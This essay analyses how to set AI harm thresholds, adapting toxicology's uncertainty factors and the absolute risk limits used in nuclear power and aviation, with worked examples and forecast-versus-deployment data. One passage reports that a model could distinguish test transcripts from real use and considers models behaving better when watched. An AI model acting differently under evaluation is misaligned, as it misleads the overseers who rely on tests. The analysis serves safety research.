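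*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on AI policy, compares AI to PFAS, a family of toxic, long-lasting chemicals found in raincoats and food packaging. Toxicologists at DuPont noticed around 1961 that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, but the company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. The essay suggests that some AI harms will also build up slowly and leave no identifiable victims. For example, a system that always ranks certain job applicants a little lower can do as much damage as one that rejects them outright, and is much harder to detect.

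The essay also recommends separating the scientific question of how large a risk is from the political question of whether to accept it, as a 1983 report by the US National Academy of Sciences did. Uncertainty factors suit that separation well because the harm limit L is a decision about what people will accept, while each factor is an estimate that can be corrected with evidence.

The best argument for using uncertainty factors is that critics can challenge each one separately. A critic can do little with a ceiling of −3 in a table of training settings. If the margin consists of named factors, the critic can challenge one without disputing the others, and the developer can reduce a factor by collecting the missing data. Poor evidence leads to a stricter test limit, so developers have a reason to improve the evidence. The method also requires less agreement than a full model of the risk.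 Experts who cannot agree on the probability of a disaster may still agree that a test is unlikely to understate real harm by more than a factor of ten.

Toxicologists also add factors when a new kind of problem requires one. In *A Method for Developing Rapid Screening Values for Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients*, Minnesota's health department screened 119 drugs that can end up in water. It used up to six factors, each set at 1, 3 or 10, including extra ones for cancer and for effects on hormones. European guidance on chemical mixtures, *Guidance on harmonised methodologies for human health, animal health and ecological risk*, allows an additional factor where chemicals may interact, but permits one above 10 only with clear evidence. Adding factors for problems specific to AI would follow this practice.

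### From a harm limit to a test limit

Suppose that each gap between testing and real use multiplies the harm rate by some number k:

real rate = test rate × k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ

The real rate then stays within L as long as the test rate is no higher than L divided by all the multipliers. Nobody knows the true multipliers, so the method replaces each with an uncertainty factor F that is large enough to cover nearly all cases:

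d = L ÷ (F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ)

Toxicologists use a test result to set a limit for people. An AI developer would instead start with the harm rate that people will accept in real use and divide it by an uncertainty factor to find the highest rate the system may show in tests.

The result is a rate, such as one dangerous answer per ten million test conversations. A developer cannot use it directly in a method like Safe RLHF, whose ceiling is a score from a cost model. Dividing a score ceiling of −3 by 90, for example, would loosen it to about −0.03. The developer could instead use the rate d as a pass mark and tighten the score ceiling until the trained model passes.

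### Six gaps between tests and use

| Gap in knowledge about an AI system | Counterpart in toxicology | Evidence that could set the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Tests differ from real use | Animals differ from people | Harm rates for the same model before and after release |
| Some users are easier to harm, such as children and people in crisis | Some people are more sensitive than others | Harm rates in real use for each group |
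| Tests are short, but people use the system for months | A short study can miss the effects of lifelong exposure | Harm rates among the same users over time |
| Nobody has tested some harms, languages or uses | Important studies are missing | How often a later test finds a worse problem than earlier ones did |
| People try to defeat the safeguards | None | How often attackers try, and how often they succeed |
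| The system becomes more capable after testing | None | Repeat tests with new tools and more computing power |

Toxicologists apply one more uncertainty factor when even the lowest dose in a study did harm. This factor has no obvious counterpart for AI systems, because a developer can measure a system's harm rate without first finding a harmless version of the system.

The factor for sensitive users depends on whom L is meant to protect. Suppose 1% of conversations involve someone in crisis, and those conversations are 50 times as likely to do harm as the rest. The overall harm rate is then only about 1.5 times the rate for everyone else, so a factor of 1.5 is enough to protect the average user. Giving people in crisis the same protection requires a factor of 50. The toxicological factor is meant to protect sensitive people, so a faithful version for AI would apply L to each group separately.

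Longer exposure usually makes a chemical more dangerous, but not always. *Focus on Chronic Exposure for Deriving Drinking Water Guidance Underestimates Potential Risk* covers 63 assessments in which Minnesota officials calculated limits for several lengths of exposure. The long-term limit was equal to or stricter than the short-term one in 45 of them. The short-term limit was the strictest in ten, in six of those because of harm to development. A year-long study of adults who use a chatbot could likewise miss harm that a teenager suffers within a week.

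Attackers fit the formula badly. Dividing by a factor assumes that a system which fails half as often in tests will also fail half as often under attack. But attackers search for the failures that remain, and they share what they find. If they account for 1 in 10,000 conversations and succeed in a tenth of those, they cause one harmful event per 100,000 conversations, however well the system handles everyone else. With L at that level, no value of d would be strict enough. It makes more sense to subtract an allowance for attacks, A, and divide only what is left:

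d = (L − A) ÷ (F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ)

A developer would estimate A from separate tests in which skilled people try to break the safeguards. If A exceeded L, the developer would need better safeguards before applying any uncertainty factor.

Later gains in capability pose a different problem because they have no natural upper bound. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test in which models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. Raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. One Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in an early evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one. An uncertainty factor for such gains would need a stated cap on computing power or an expiry date.

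Retesting may work better than a factor here. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) counted both what a model could already do and what it could do after further improvements that cost less than 1% as much as its training. According to *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company also at one stage retested its most capable model every three months to allow for later fine-tuning.

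### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about medicines, and a conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. The numbers here are invented. The harm limit L is 1 in 100,000 conversations. Test questions are probably clearer than those of a frightened parent, so the gap between tests and real use gets a factor of 10. Smaller dosing errors can harm frail patients and small children than would harm other people, so this difference gets a factor of 3. Long use gets another factor of 3, because people may describe their symptoms less carefully once they are used to the chatbot.

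The other gaps get a factor of 1. The developer has tested every common drug and will not change the model, and few people have a reason to trick a chatbot into giving them the wrong dose. The test limit is therefore

d = (1 ÷ 100,000) ÷ (10 × 3 × 3) = 1 in 9 million

With EPA's rounding, the 90 would become 100 and the limit 1 in 10 million. For a service with a million conversations a day, L allows ten dangerous answers a day in real use. In the same number of test conversations, d allows about one every nine days. (Showing that a system meets such a low rate takes tens of millions of test conversations, which is a difficulty in itself.)

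The example works because its uncertainty factors are modest. For a harm such as helping someone to start an epidemic, most of the gaps would probably need a factor of at least 10. Six factors of 10 multiply to a million, which would reduce the same L to a d of 1 in 100 billion. EPA's panel recommended against setting a number for a chemical with four or more such gaps, and by that rule the evidence on the worst AI harms is too poor to use this method.

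### How far pre-release forecasts miss

Only the factor for differences between tests and real use has much published evidence behind it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of bad behaviour in OpenAI's models with what happened after release. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. They then had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of bad behaviour in these replies and, after release, in real use.

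For GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, the results included these:

| Behaviour | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Real use per 100,000 replies | Real use ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
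| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

A factor of 3 would have covered 17 of the 20 behaviours, and a factor of 10 would have covered 19. In the middle of the range, real use was about 1.2 times as bad as the forecast. The 21-fold miss was, by luck, for a behaviour more embarrassing than dangerous, but the next large miss might involve something worse.

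A factor of 10 therefore looks reasonable for this test and this release. Twenty behaviours are too few to support a much broader conclusion, because the 95% coverage depends on a single miss. The simulation was also no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model, GPT-5.2. Under that assumption, a factor of 10 would have covered all 20 behaviours, since the largest error was about fivefold. The same approach would have done less well a few months earlier, when extremist content became about 18 times as common between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, although those rates rest on a handful of cases.

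The size of the factor also depends on the kind of test. OpenAI tests its models on hard prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content in response to 16.9% of the relevant prompts, but in only 13.7 of every 100,000 replies in real use, a rate about 1,200 times lower. It produced no extremist content on the hard prompts but 4.6 cases per 100,000 replies in real use, and multiplying a test rate of zero by any factor still gives zero. Repeating each prompt many times helps to reveal such failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each model to 90 prompts and found that models with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in expected failures.

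The OpenAI figures do not help much with the other factors. They count replies that a grader disliked rather than injuries, and do not separate children or people in crisis from other users. They also leave out business customers, coding tools and conversations with attached files. The three behaviours that a factor of 3 failed to cover included encouraging emotional dependence, the behaviour most likely to matter over months of use. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to study long use directly.

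### Safety margins in rules and company policies

The nearest rule in force is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to comply with the AI Act. Measure 4.1 of its safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for changes in the sources of risk, such as capability gained after testing; weak assessments, such as tests that miss some of what a model can do; and safeguards that people bypass or disable.

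These grounds overlap with several of the six gaps, although the list does not mention sensitive users or long exposure by name. The Code does not set the size of the margin. Under Measure 4.1, the margin should be "appropriate for the systemic risk", and the glossary defines "appropriate" without a number. Developers have to describe the margin in a report to the regulator. They also choose the level of risk that the margin protects, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for complying with the Code, says that margins are "applied based on uncertainty levels".

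Measure 4.1 could eventually lead to numerical margins because it requires developers to consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The comparison by Williams and colleagues is a record of that accuracy. A developer whose forecasts have been off by a factor of up to 21 would struggle to defend a margin of 2.

A few AI safety margins are numerical, but they apply to something other than a harm rate. A reader's comment on *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* tentatively suggests that Anthropic kept a sixfold buffer in "effective compute" between its warning tests and the capability they were meant to warn about. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* recommends, also tentatively, that companies set one risk threshold two orders of magnitude below the next. Lehman and Fitzhugh proposed the same factor of 100 for food chemicals, but the IAPS factor separates two levels of safeguards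 and doesn't correspond to specific gaps in knowledge. Anterola and colleagues derive their thresholds for cyberattacks from expected harm.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a simpler precaution, in which developers could require the upper end of the confidence interval for a model's contribution to risk, and not just the average, to be below the threshold. This is a good way to allow for a small sample, but it doesn't help with an unrepresentative one, because a million more conversations with healthy adults would narrow the interval without revealing anything about children.

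### Choosing L, and whether any exposure is harmless

Uncertainty factors cannot determine L. Toxicologists start from a dose found by experiment, but no experiment can show how many dangerous answers people ought to accept. If L is arbitrary, L divided by 90 is also arbitrary, though it looks more scientific than it is. Defenders of the method can reply that toxicologists make value judgements too, such as deciding to protect all but the most sensitive 1% of people, and that keeping L separate from the margin at least makes the judgement easy to find. This is a fair reply, but the method still helps set only the margin, not L.

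Another objection is that AI may have no harmless level of exposure, because every conversation with a chatbot may carry some small chance of harm. This is a weaker objection than it seems, because L is already a rate above zero. The method is closer to how regulators treat carcinogens, for which they choose a tolerable risk, than to how they treat ordinary poisons. But it would be misleading to call the result a safe level.

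Unlike a daily dose limit, a limit on the rate of harm per conversation also doesn't limit how much harm one person is exposed to. If L is 1 in 100,000, someone who has 50 conversations a day with the medical chatbot has about a 1 in 6 chance of receiving at least one dangerous answer in a year. A limit per user per year would be closer to what toxicologists do.

The argument over thresholds is partly political, because changing a default assumption can loosen a limit without any new evidence. The essay on forever chemicals gives the example of a 2025 executive order that directed US nuclear regulators to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, but cited no evidence. An AI company that chose its own uncertainty factors could relax its limits in the same way, by changing a factor of 10 to 3.

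### Models that change faster than studies finish

An uncertainty factor measured on one AI model could be obsolete before anyone used it. A lifetime study in rats takes about two years, but OpenAI released four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. By the time Williams and colleagues published their results in July, GPT-5.5 had been out for three months. The essay on forever chemicals notes a similar weakness in its own analogy, since the physics of radiation is stable, whereas a small change to a model can alter how safe it is.

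Toxicologists estimate an uncertainty factor from many old chemicals instead of measuring one for each new chemical, and assume that the new one is not too unusual. A developer could do the same with past releases, because the factor mainly describes how well a testing procedure predicts real use. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. They attribute most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4 to differences between the test software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so better engineering might reduce the factor a developer needs from 10 to 3.

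This reply is weaker if developers train their models to do well on the test, a problem that does not arise with chemicals. A low test rate would then be less reliable evidence of good behaviour than it used to be, and a factor based on past releases would be too small.

### Errors with a common cause

If each factor covers 95% of cases, toxicology's method for combining errors gives a combined factor for the worked example of about 16 when the errors are independent, 42 when their correlation is 0.5, and the full 90 when they are perfectly correlated. The test limit is therefore between 1 in 1.6 million and 1 in 9 million, depending on the correlation, which nobody has measured.

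The errors that the different factors cover could plausibly be highly correlated, because models can often tell when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts of its own behaviour into tests and real conversations. It identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of conventional test, and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will understate the harm to ordinary users, children and long-term users all at once, and multiplying all the factors together then looks much less excessive.

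*Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects*, a European assessment of pesticides that affect the thyroid, illustrates how much correlation between errors can matter. It estimated that the chance of highly exposed Belgian adults falling short of the usual hundredfold margin was 0.25% if errors about diet and errors about toxicity were independent, and 2.2% if they were perfectly correlated.

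Errors can also offset one another. In the OpenAI study, differences in the test software and in the mix of conversations sometimes pushed a forecast in opposite directions. Multiplying separate factors for these differences would have been too cautious. A developer without data on correlations has some reason to multiply all the factors together, but should expect to relax the limit if the errors turn out to be unrelated.

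### What a strict test limit costs

A chatbot can meet almost any test limit by refusing to answer. If it will not discuss children's doses, some parents will guess and get them wrong. The toxicological formula has no term for harm caused by refusals, because it considers only the harm from taking in too much of a chemical. In the worked example, a combined factor of 90 makes the test limit more than five times as strict as a factor of 16. If the errors are independent, users would lose useful answers for little extra protection. The essay on forever chemicals adds that restrictions on systems that produce text raise questions of free expression, unlike restrictions on industrial chemicals.

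One remedy is to count harmful refusals as a separate kind of harm with its own limit. A developer could then no longer meet the standard by making the chatbot useless. Perhaps no available model would meet both limits, which would be worth knowing before release. Anyone who thinks the standard is too strict can still argue for a higher L. That would be more honest than reducing an uncertainty factor, since the size of a factor is supposed to depend only on the evidence.

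### Data that would settle whether the factors work

Toxicologists can check an uncertainty factor against data. *Current pesticide dietary risk assessment in light of comparable animal study NOAELs* divided the no-harm dose from a shorter study of a pesticide by the no-harm dose from a long-term study of the same pesticide. A ratio of 3 means the shorter study made the pesticide look three times as safe as it was. The spread of these ratios across many pesticides shows how large the factor for short studies needs to be.

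For AI, the equivalent is the real harm rate divided by the test rate, for the same model and the same definition of harm. Researchers would need these ratios for many releases from several developers. They would also need to separate users by age, vulnerability and length of use, and link at least some bad answers to what happened to people afterwards. They could then find the factor that covers 95% of cases for each gap. They could also check whether large errors tend to occur together, which would show whether the medical chatbot needs a combined factor nearer 16 or 90.

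If the ratios for a given test stay in a similar range from one release to the next, a factor based on past releases is a sensible guide to the next one. If they vary widely, or if the worst misses keep coming from behaviour that nobody had seen before, no fixed factor will work.

Developers currently hold most of this information. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see real conversations, because they are private. Public transcripts are a partial substitute. When Williams and colleagues based their forecasts on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

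Toxicologists are still debating their own uncertainty factors. *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the European Food Safety Authority convene international experts to re-examine the basis of the factor of 100, and repeats that good data should replace default factors where available. For common harms, AI developers could get such data much sooner than toxicologists did, since a popular chatbot produces millions of conversations within days of its release. Data on rare catastrophes are harder to get. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. If a harm has never occurred, developers have no real-world rate to compare with the test rate, so any factor for it is a guess.

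## Absolute limits, as in nuclear power and aviation

An uncertainty factor converts a harm limit into a stricter limit for tests, but someone still has to set the harm limit. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft have done this for decades by stating the highest probability they will tolerate for an accident of a given severity. They expect designers to stay below it. Supporters of absolute limits want governments to do the same for AI.

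The moral argument for absolute limits is based on rights. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a policy document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes an "equity-based criterion", under which everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. A risk above that level is unacceptable whatever benefits it brings to other people. Cost-benefit analysis alone sets no such limit, so a large enough benefit to many people could justify almost any danger to a few.

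### A thousandth of the other risks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the final version of its safety goals in 1986. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history of the policy, gives the wording. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and the commission attached two numbers to that idea:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
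- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Accidents killed roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year in the 1980s, so the accident limit was about 1 in 2 million a year. Cancer killed about 1 in 500 a year, so the cancer limit was about 1 in 500,000 a year.

The commission chose 0.1% because it thought people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry about a risk that small. It added that a somewhat larger risk would not necessarily be significant. The commission therefore did not calculate the number but judged how much risk neighbours should have to accept.

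Nobody can check a limit of 1 in 2 million by counting deaths, so the NRC's advisers proposed targets for earlier events in an accident, which are easier to check. A core should melt less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan describe these two figures as levels that US operators must show they meet, and give a core-damage limit for France that is ten times stricter. The 1986 policy was looser than this, because the commission left out the core-melt figure and did not allow the safety goals to be the sole basis for a licensing decision.

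### Three bands of risk in Britain

HSE sorts risks into three bands. A risk in the top band is unacceptable, and the activity must change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. A risk in the bottom band is broadly acceptable. A risk in the middle band is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

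HSE explained how it chose the boundaries in a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. It set the upper limit for workers at a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year, the highest that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 a year, because people cannot choose whether to live with a hazardous plant. That limit happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The boundary of the bottom band is 1 in a million a year, about the risk of being electrocuted at home, and people do not change their behaviour because of a risk that small.

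The division by ten resembles the toxicologists' factors, and HSE gave about as little reason for choosing ten as the toxicologists gave for theirs. HSE also set a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year for new nuclear stations, following a public inquiry, and noted that this was "broadly achievable and measurable".

HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". Most of the work of making British industry safer deals with risks already well below them. In 1999/2000, for instance, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, about a twentieth of the limit. Domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, yet HSE still pursued landlords who skipped safety checks, because the public cared about those deaths.

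### One in a billion flight hours

The best-known number in aviation applies to a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems, one that would normally destroy the aircraft. Its probability should be no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. European guidance for aircraft designers, *AMJ 25.1309*, sets out the derivation:

1. Airliners had historically had about one serious accident per million flight hours.
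2. The aircraft's own systems caused about 10% of these, or one per 10 million hours.
3. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together get a limit of 1 in 10 million per hour.
4. An aircraft has perhaps 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, so each gets a hundredth of the total, or 1 in a billion.

According to the guidance, regulators chose the figure of 100 "arbitrarily". The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a different account of the third step. It says that systems had caused about four accidents per 10 million hours, and that regulators set the limit to improve on that record. In both accounts, regulators started from a count of real accidents.

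Aviation regulators do not rely on probability limits alone. US rules also forbid designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely the failure is. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, exempts some cabin safety equipment from the probability limits. Too many different events can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine how likely one is, so the agency requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

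### Lower probabilities for larger death tolls

Aviation regulators set stricter limits for more severe failures. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that tabulates limits from many industries, lists the American ones. A failure that significantly adds to the crew's workload should happen less than once per 100,000 flight hours, one that kills or seriously injures a few people less than once per 10 million hours, and a catastrophic one less than once per billion hours.

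Nuclear and chemical regulators often draw a curve instead. The British nuclear engineer F. R. Farmer suggested one of the earliest in 1967, with the frequency of an accident on one axis and the amount of radioactive iodine released on the other. The usual modern version, an FN-curve, plots the number of deaths N against the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. A limit then takes the form

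F ≤ C ÷ N^a

where C sets how strict the limit is overall, and a sets how quickly it tightens as accidents get bigger. If a is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. If a is 2, it has to be a hundred times rarer.

HSE supplies one point from which to draw such a line. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. That figure goes back to a group of oil and chemical installations on Canvey Island, near London. After safety improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk there to be just tolerable. Extending the line from that point gives these limits:

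| Deaths | Highest yearly frequency if a = 1 | Highest yearly frequency if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

The value chosen for a matters a great deal for the largest disasters, and there is little agreement on it. In 1980, the NRC's advisers proposed raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that one accident with 1,000 deaths would count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths. General Atomics offered two limit lines for society to choose from. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, one allowed 100 cancer deaths and the other 0.1.

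Official limits vary just as widely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British regulators of dangerous cargo accept 1 in a million a year, while the Swiss environment office accepts only 1 in 100 billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels. Limits on the risk to one individual vary much less, and many regulators use 1 in a million a year. But most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

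### Proposals for AI

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. The thresholds companies had published by then described capabilities. Koessler and colleagues argue that a capability threshold does not show how much risk remains below it. A company that sets one threshold for biology and another for hacking may be tolerating very different chances of mass death without knowing it. Risk thresholds express both dangers in the same units. They also make it harder for a company to estimate the risk first and then decide that the result is acceptable.

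They take the objections seriously, though. There have been few AI disasters to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. A firm limit also creates an incentive to produce low estimates. So they recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

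An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose the limit for one model is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a successful biological attack. Experts expect two groups a year to attempt one, and think that a tenth of such groups would use this model. The model would then feature in 0.2 attempts a year, and it may raise the chance of success in each by at most

0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

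The developer would look for the lowest level of biological skill that could help an attacker that much, and require stronger safeguards at or above that level. If experts expected ten groups a year instead of two, the permitted increase would fall to 1 in 10,000. The experts still have to guess, but they can do it before the company is under pressure to release a model. Koessler and colleagues want this calculation to help set the capability threshold, not determine it alone.

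*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, covers a wider range of harms, including discrimination, economic disruption, weapons and cyberattacks. Its central advice is to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds while data are scarce, and to prevent intolerable outcomes instead of responding to them afterwards.

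A risk limit is useful only if someone can estimate the risk. Nuclear engineers do this with probabilistic risk assessment, in which they trace each sequence of failures that could lead to an accident and multiply the probabilities of the failures in it. In an example from HSE's 1992 document, the main pumps that feed water to the boilers fail once in 100 years, and the system that should then shut down the reactor fails once in 100,000 attempts. The two fail together about once in 10 million years, provided that nothing causes both failures.

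Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to apply probabilistic risk assessment to AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors cannot break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and a capable system may fail in ways its designers never listed. They therefore trace how a system's abilities could lead to harm in society, place the likelihood and severity of each route in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their assumptions. This produces an estimate to compare with a limit, but the limit itself must be set separately.

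Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has asked companies to show that the yearly risk of losing control of their systems is below 1 in 100 million, and compared this to the requirements for nuclear reactors. His limit is a hundred times stricter than the American guideline for a large radioactive release. The physicist Max Tegmark has urged companies to calculate their probability of losing control, much as Arthur Compton considered the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He mainly asks for an estimate, so a company could comply and still release a very dangerous system.

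Whether Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million per year is strict enough depends on the kind of limit it is compared with. If losing control would kill all 8 billion people on Earth, each person's yearly risk would be a hundredth of what HSE calls broadly acceptable. But on the Canvey Island line with a = 1, an accident with 8 billion deaths should have a yearly probability below 1 in 800 billion, so by that standard Russell's limit is 8,000 times too lax. HSE meant its figure for industrial sites, and a line extended that far deserves little weight. Still, a limit on each person's risk clearly misses something when everyone would die together.

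*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* argues that people should accept a far lower risk of extinction than of a skyscraper collapsing. It also argues that regulators shouldn't ask for "fake low probabilities", which they would probably get if they asked for a probability of 1 in 800 billion.

### Dividing one limit among many developers

A limit for society as a whole has to be turned into a limit for each developer before anyone can apply it. HSE faced this problem with reactors. In 1988 it suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years across a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. By 1992 it had decided to limit the risk of a major accident at each plant instead, because nobody knew how risky future designs would be and the government would have to approve stations one at a time.

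Suppose a government borrowed the 1988 figure and allowed AI as a whole a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a disaster that kills several hundred people. With D developers, each of which has U conversations a year, an equal division gives

limit per developer per year = (1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ D

limit per conversation = (1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ (D × U)

| Developers | Conversations a day for each | Limit per developer per year | Limit per conversation |
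|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 180 trillion |
| 5 | 1 billion | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 18 quadrillion |
| 50 | 100 million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 18 quadrillion |
| 50 | 1 billion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 180 quadrillion |

A developer that runs four equally risky models would have to divide its share by four, so with five developers the limit for each model would be 1 in 200,000 a year.

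The limit per developer depends on the number of developers, and the limit per conversation depends only on total use. Neither number is known in advance. When a new company enters the market, the regulator has to tighten everyone else's limit, draw on a share held in reserve, or let the total risk rise. Dividing the limit equally among developers also allows a company with a thousand users the same risk of causing a disaster as one with a billion. Dividing it by use would fix that, but it suits some harms badly, because one capable terrorist is as dangerous among a thousand users as among a billion. If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can count the conversations.

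The limit per conversation is useless in practice for disasters, because a service with a billion conversations a day would need 50,000 years to reach 18 quadrillion conversations. It is much more sensible for common harms, such as wrong advice about medicines, although the permitted number of harms grows with use, as it does under a limit per flight hour.

A limit that covers fewer kinds of harm also has to be stricter. US regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. When they combined the three, they set the limit at 100 in a million, about the sum of the separate limits. An AI limit that covered only biological attacks would have to be stricter than one that covered every way AI could kill people.

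### Limits that came from what engineers could achieve

Critics can fairly say that these numbers worked because the industries were ready for them. Aviation regulators had an accident record and required new aircraft to match it. The nuclear industry could already meet HSE's benchmark for new reactors, and the Canvey Island figure described a site after its improvements. The NRC's advisers worried that nobody could demonstrate a core-melt frequency much below 1 in 10,000, and emphasised containing accidents as well as preventing them. Each limit depended as much on engineering as on ethics. AI has no comparable accident record, and a developer may replace a model within months, whereas an airliner design flies for decades.

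The reply is that a limit states a value, which people can settle before they can measure the risk well. The history of nuclear power partly supports this. Limits came before good measurement, but regulators didn't rely on them until the measurement had improved. Farmer proposed his curve in 1967, and US officials suggested a limit of 1 in a million per reactor-year for serious accidents in 1973. According to the NRC history, no method for calculating the risk of an ordinary American reactor existed until 1975. The agency's advisers argued in 1979 that numerical goals would be useful yardsticks even where engineering judgement had to decide the case. But the commission first adopted goals in 1983, for a two-year trial in which it did not use them in licensing. It adopted the final version in 1986, after the method had developed for a decade, and then used the goals mostly to judge its own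 rules.

Enforcing a limit too early may do harm, because a bad estimate can look like proof of safety. Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two nuclear plants in Tennessee, have the same Westinghouse design and the same owner. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of how the industry calculates risk, reports that Watts Bar at first appeared 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah. After recalculation, it appeared only twice as likely. The recalculation may well have been right, but if a plant fails a limit and then passes it without any physical change, the public has little reason for confidence. AI estimates are open to much more revision of this kind.

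Absolute limits are particularly hard to apply to software. In 1992, HSE would not accept a claim that reactor safety software failed less often than about once in 10,000 times it was needed. Designers who wanted a lower figure had to add a simpler, hard-wired system as a backup. That software was small and programmers had written every line, while a language model has billions of numerical weights that nobody chose individually. By the same reasoning, an AI developer who claims a probability of disaster below 1 in a million should have to point to safeguards outside the model, such as checks on who can order dangerous DNA, and not rely on the model's good behaviour alone.

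These objections count more against strict numerical enforcement than against having a ceiling. A government could reasonably declare today that a 1 in 100 chance per year of an AI disaster killing a million people is intolerable, since every official limit mentioned here is far stricter. That ceiling would already be useful if the developers' own experts could not agree that the risk was below it. But a regulator could not use it to judge whether a system at 1 in 200,000 was better than one at 1 in 20,000.

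### Evidence that would make a limit usable

Regulators would need risk estimates that are consistent across assessors. If separate teams assessed the same model independently and their answers usually fell within a factor of ten, a limit could at least distinguish between systems whose risks differ by a factor of a hundred. Regulators would also need records of near misses, such as attacks that a safeguard stopped at the last step, because these happen often enough to count. They could compare a risk model's prediction of 50 near misses a year with what happened, but they could not do this for a prediction of one disaster in 10,000 years.

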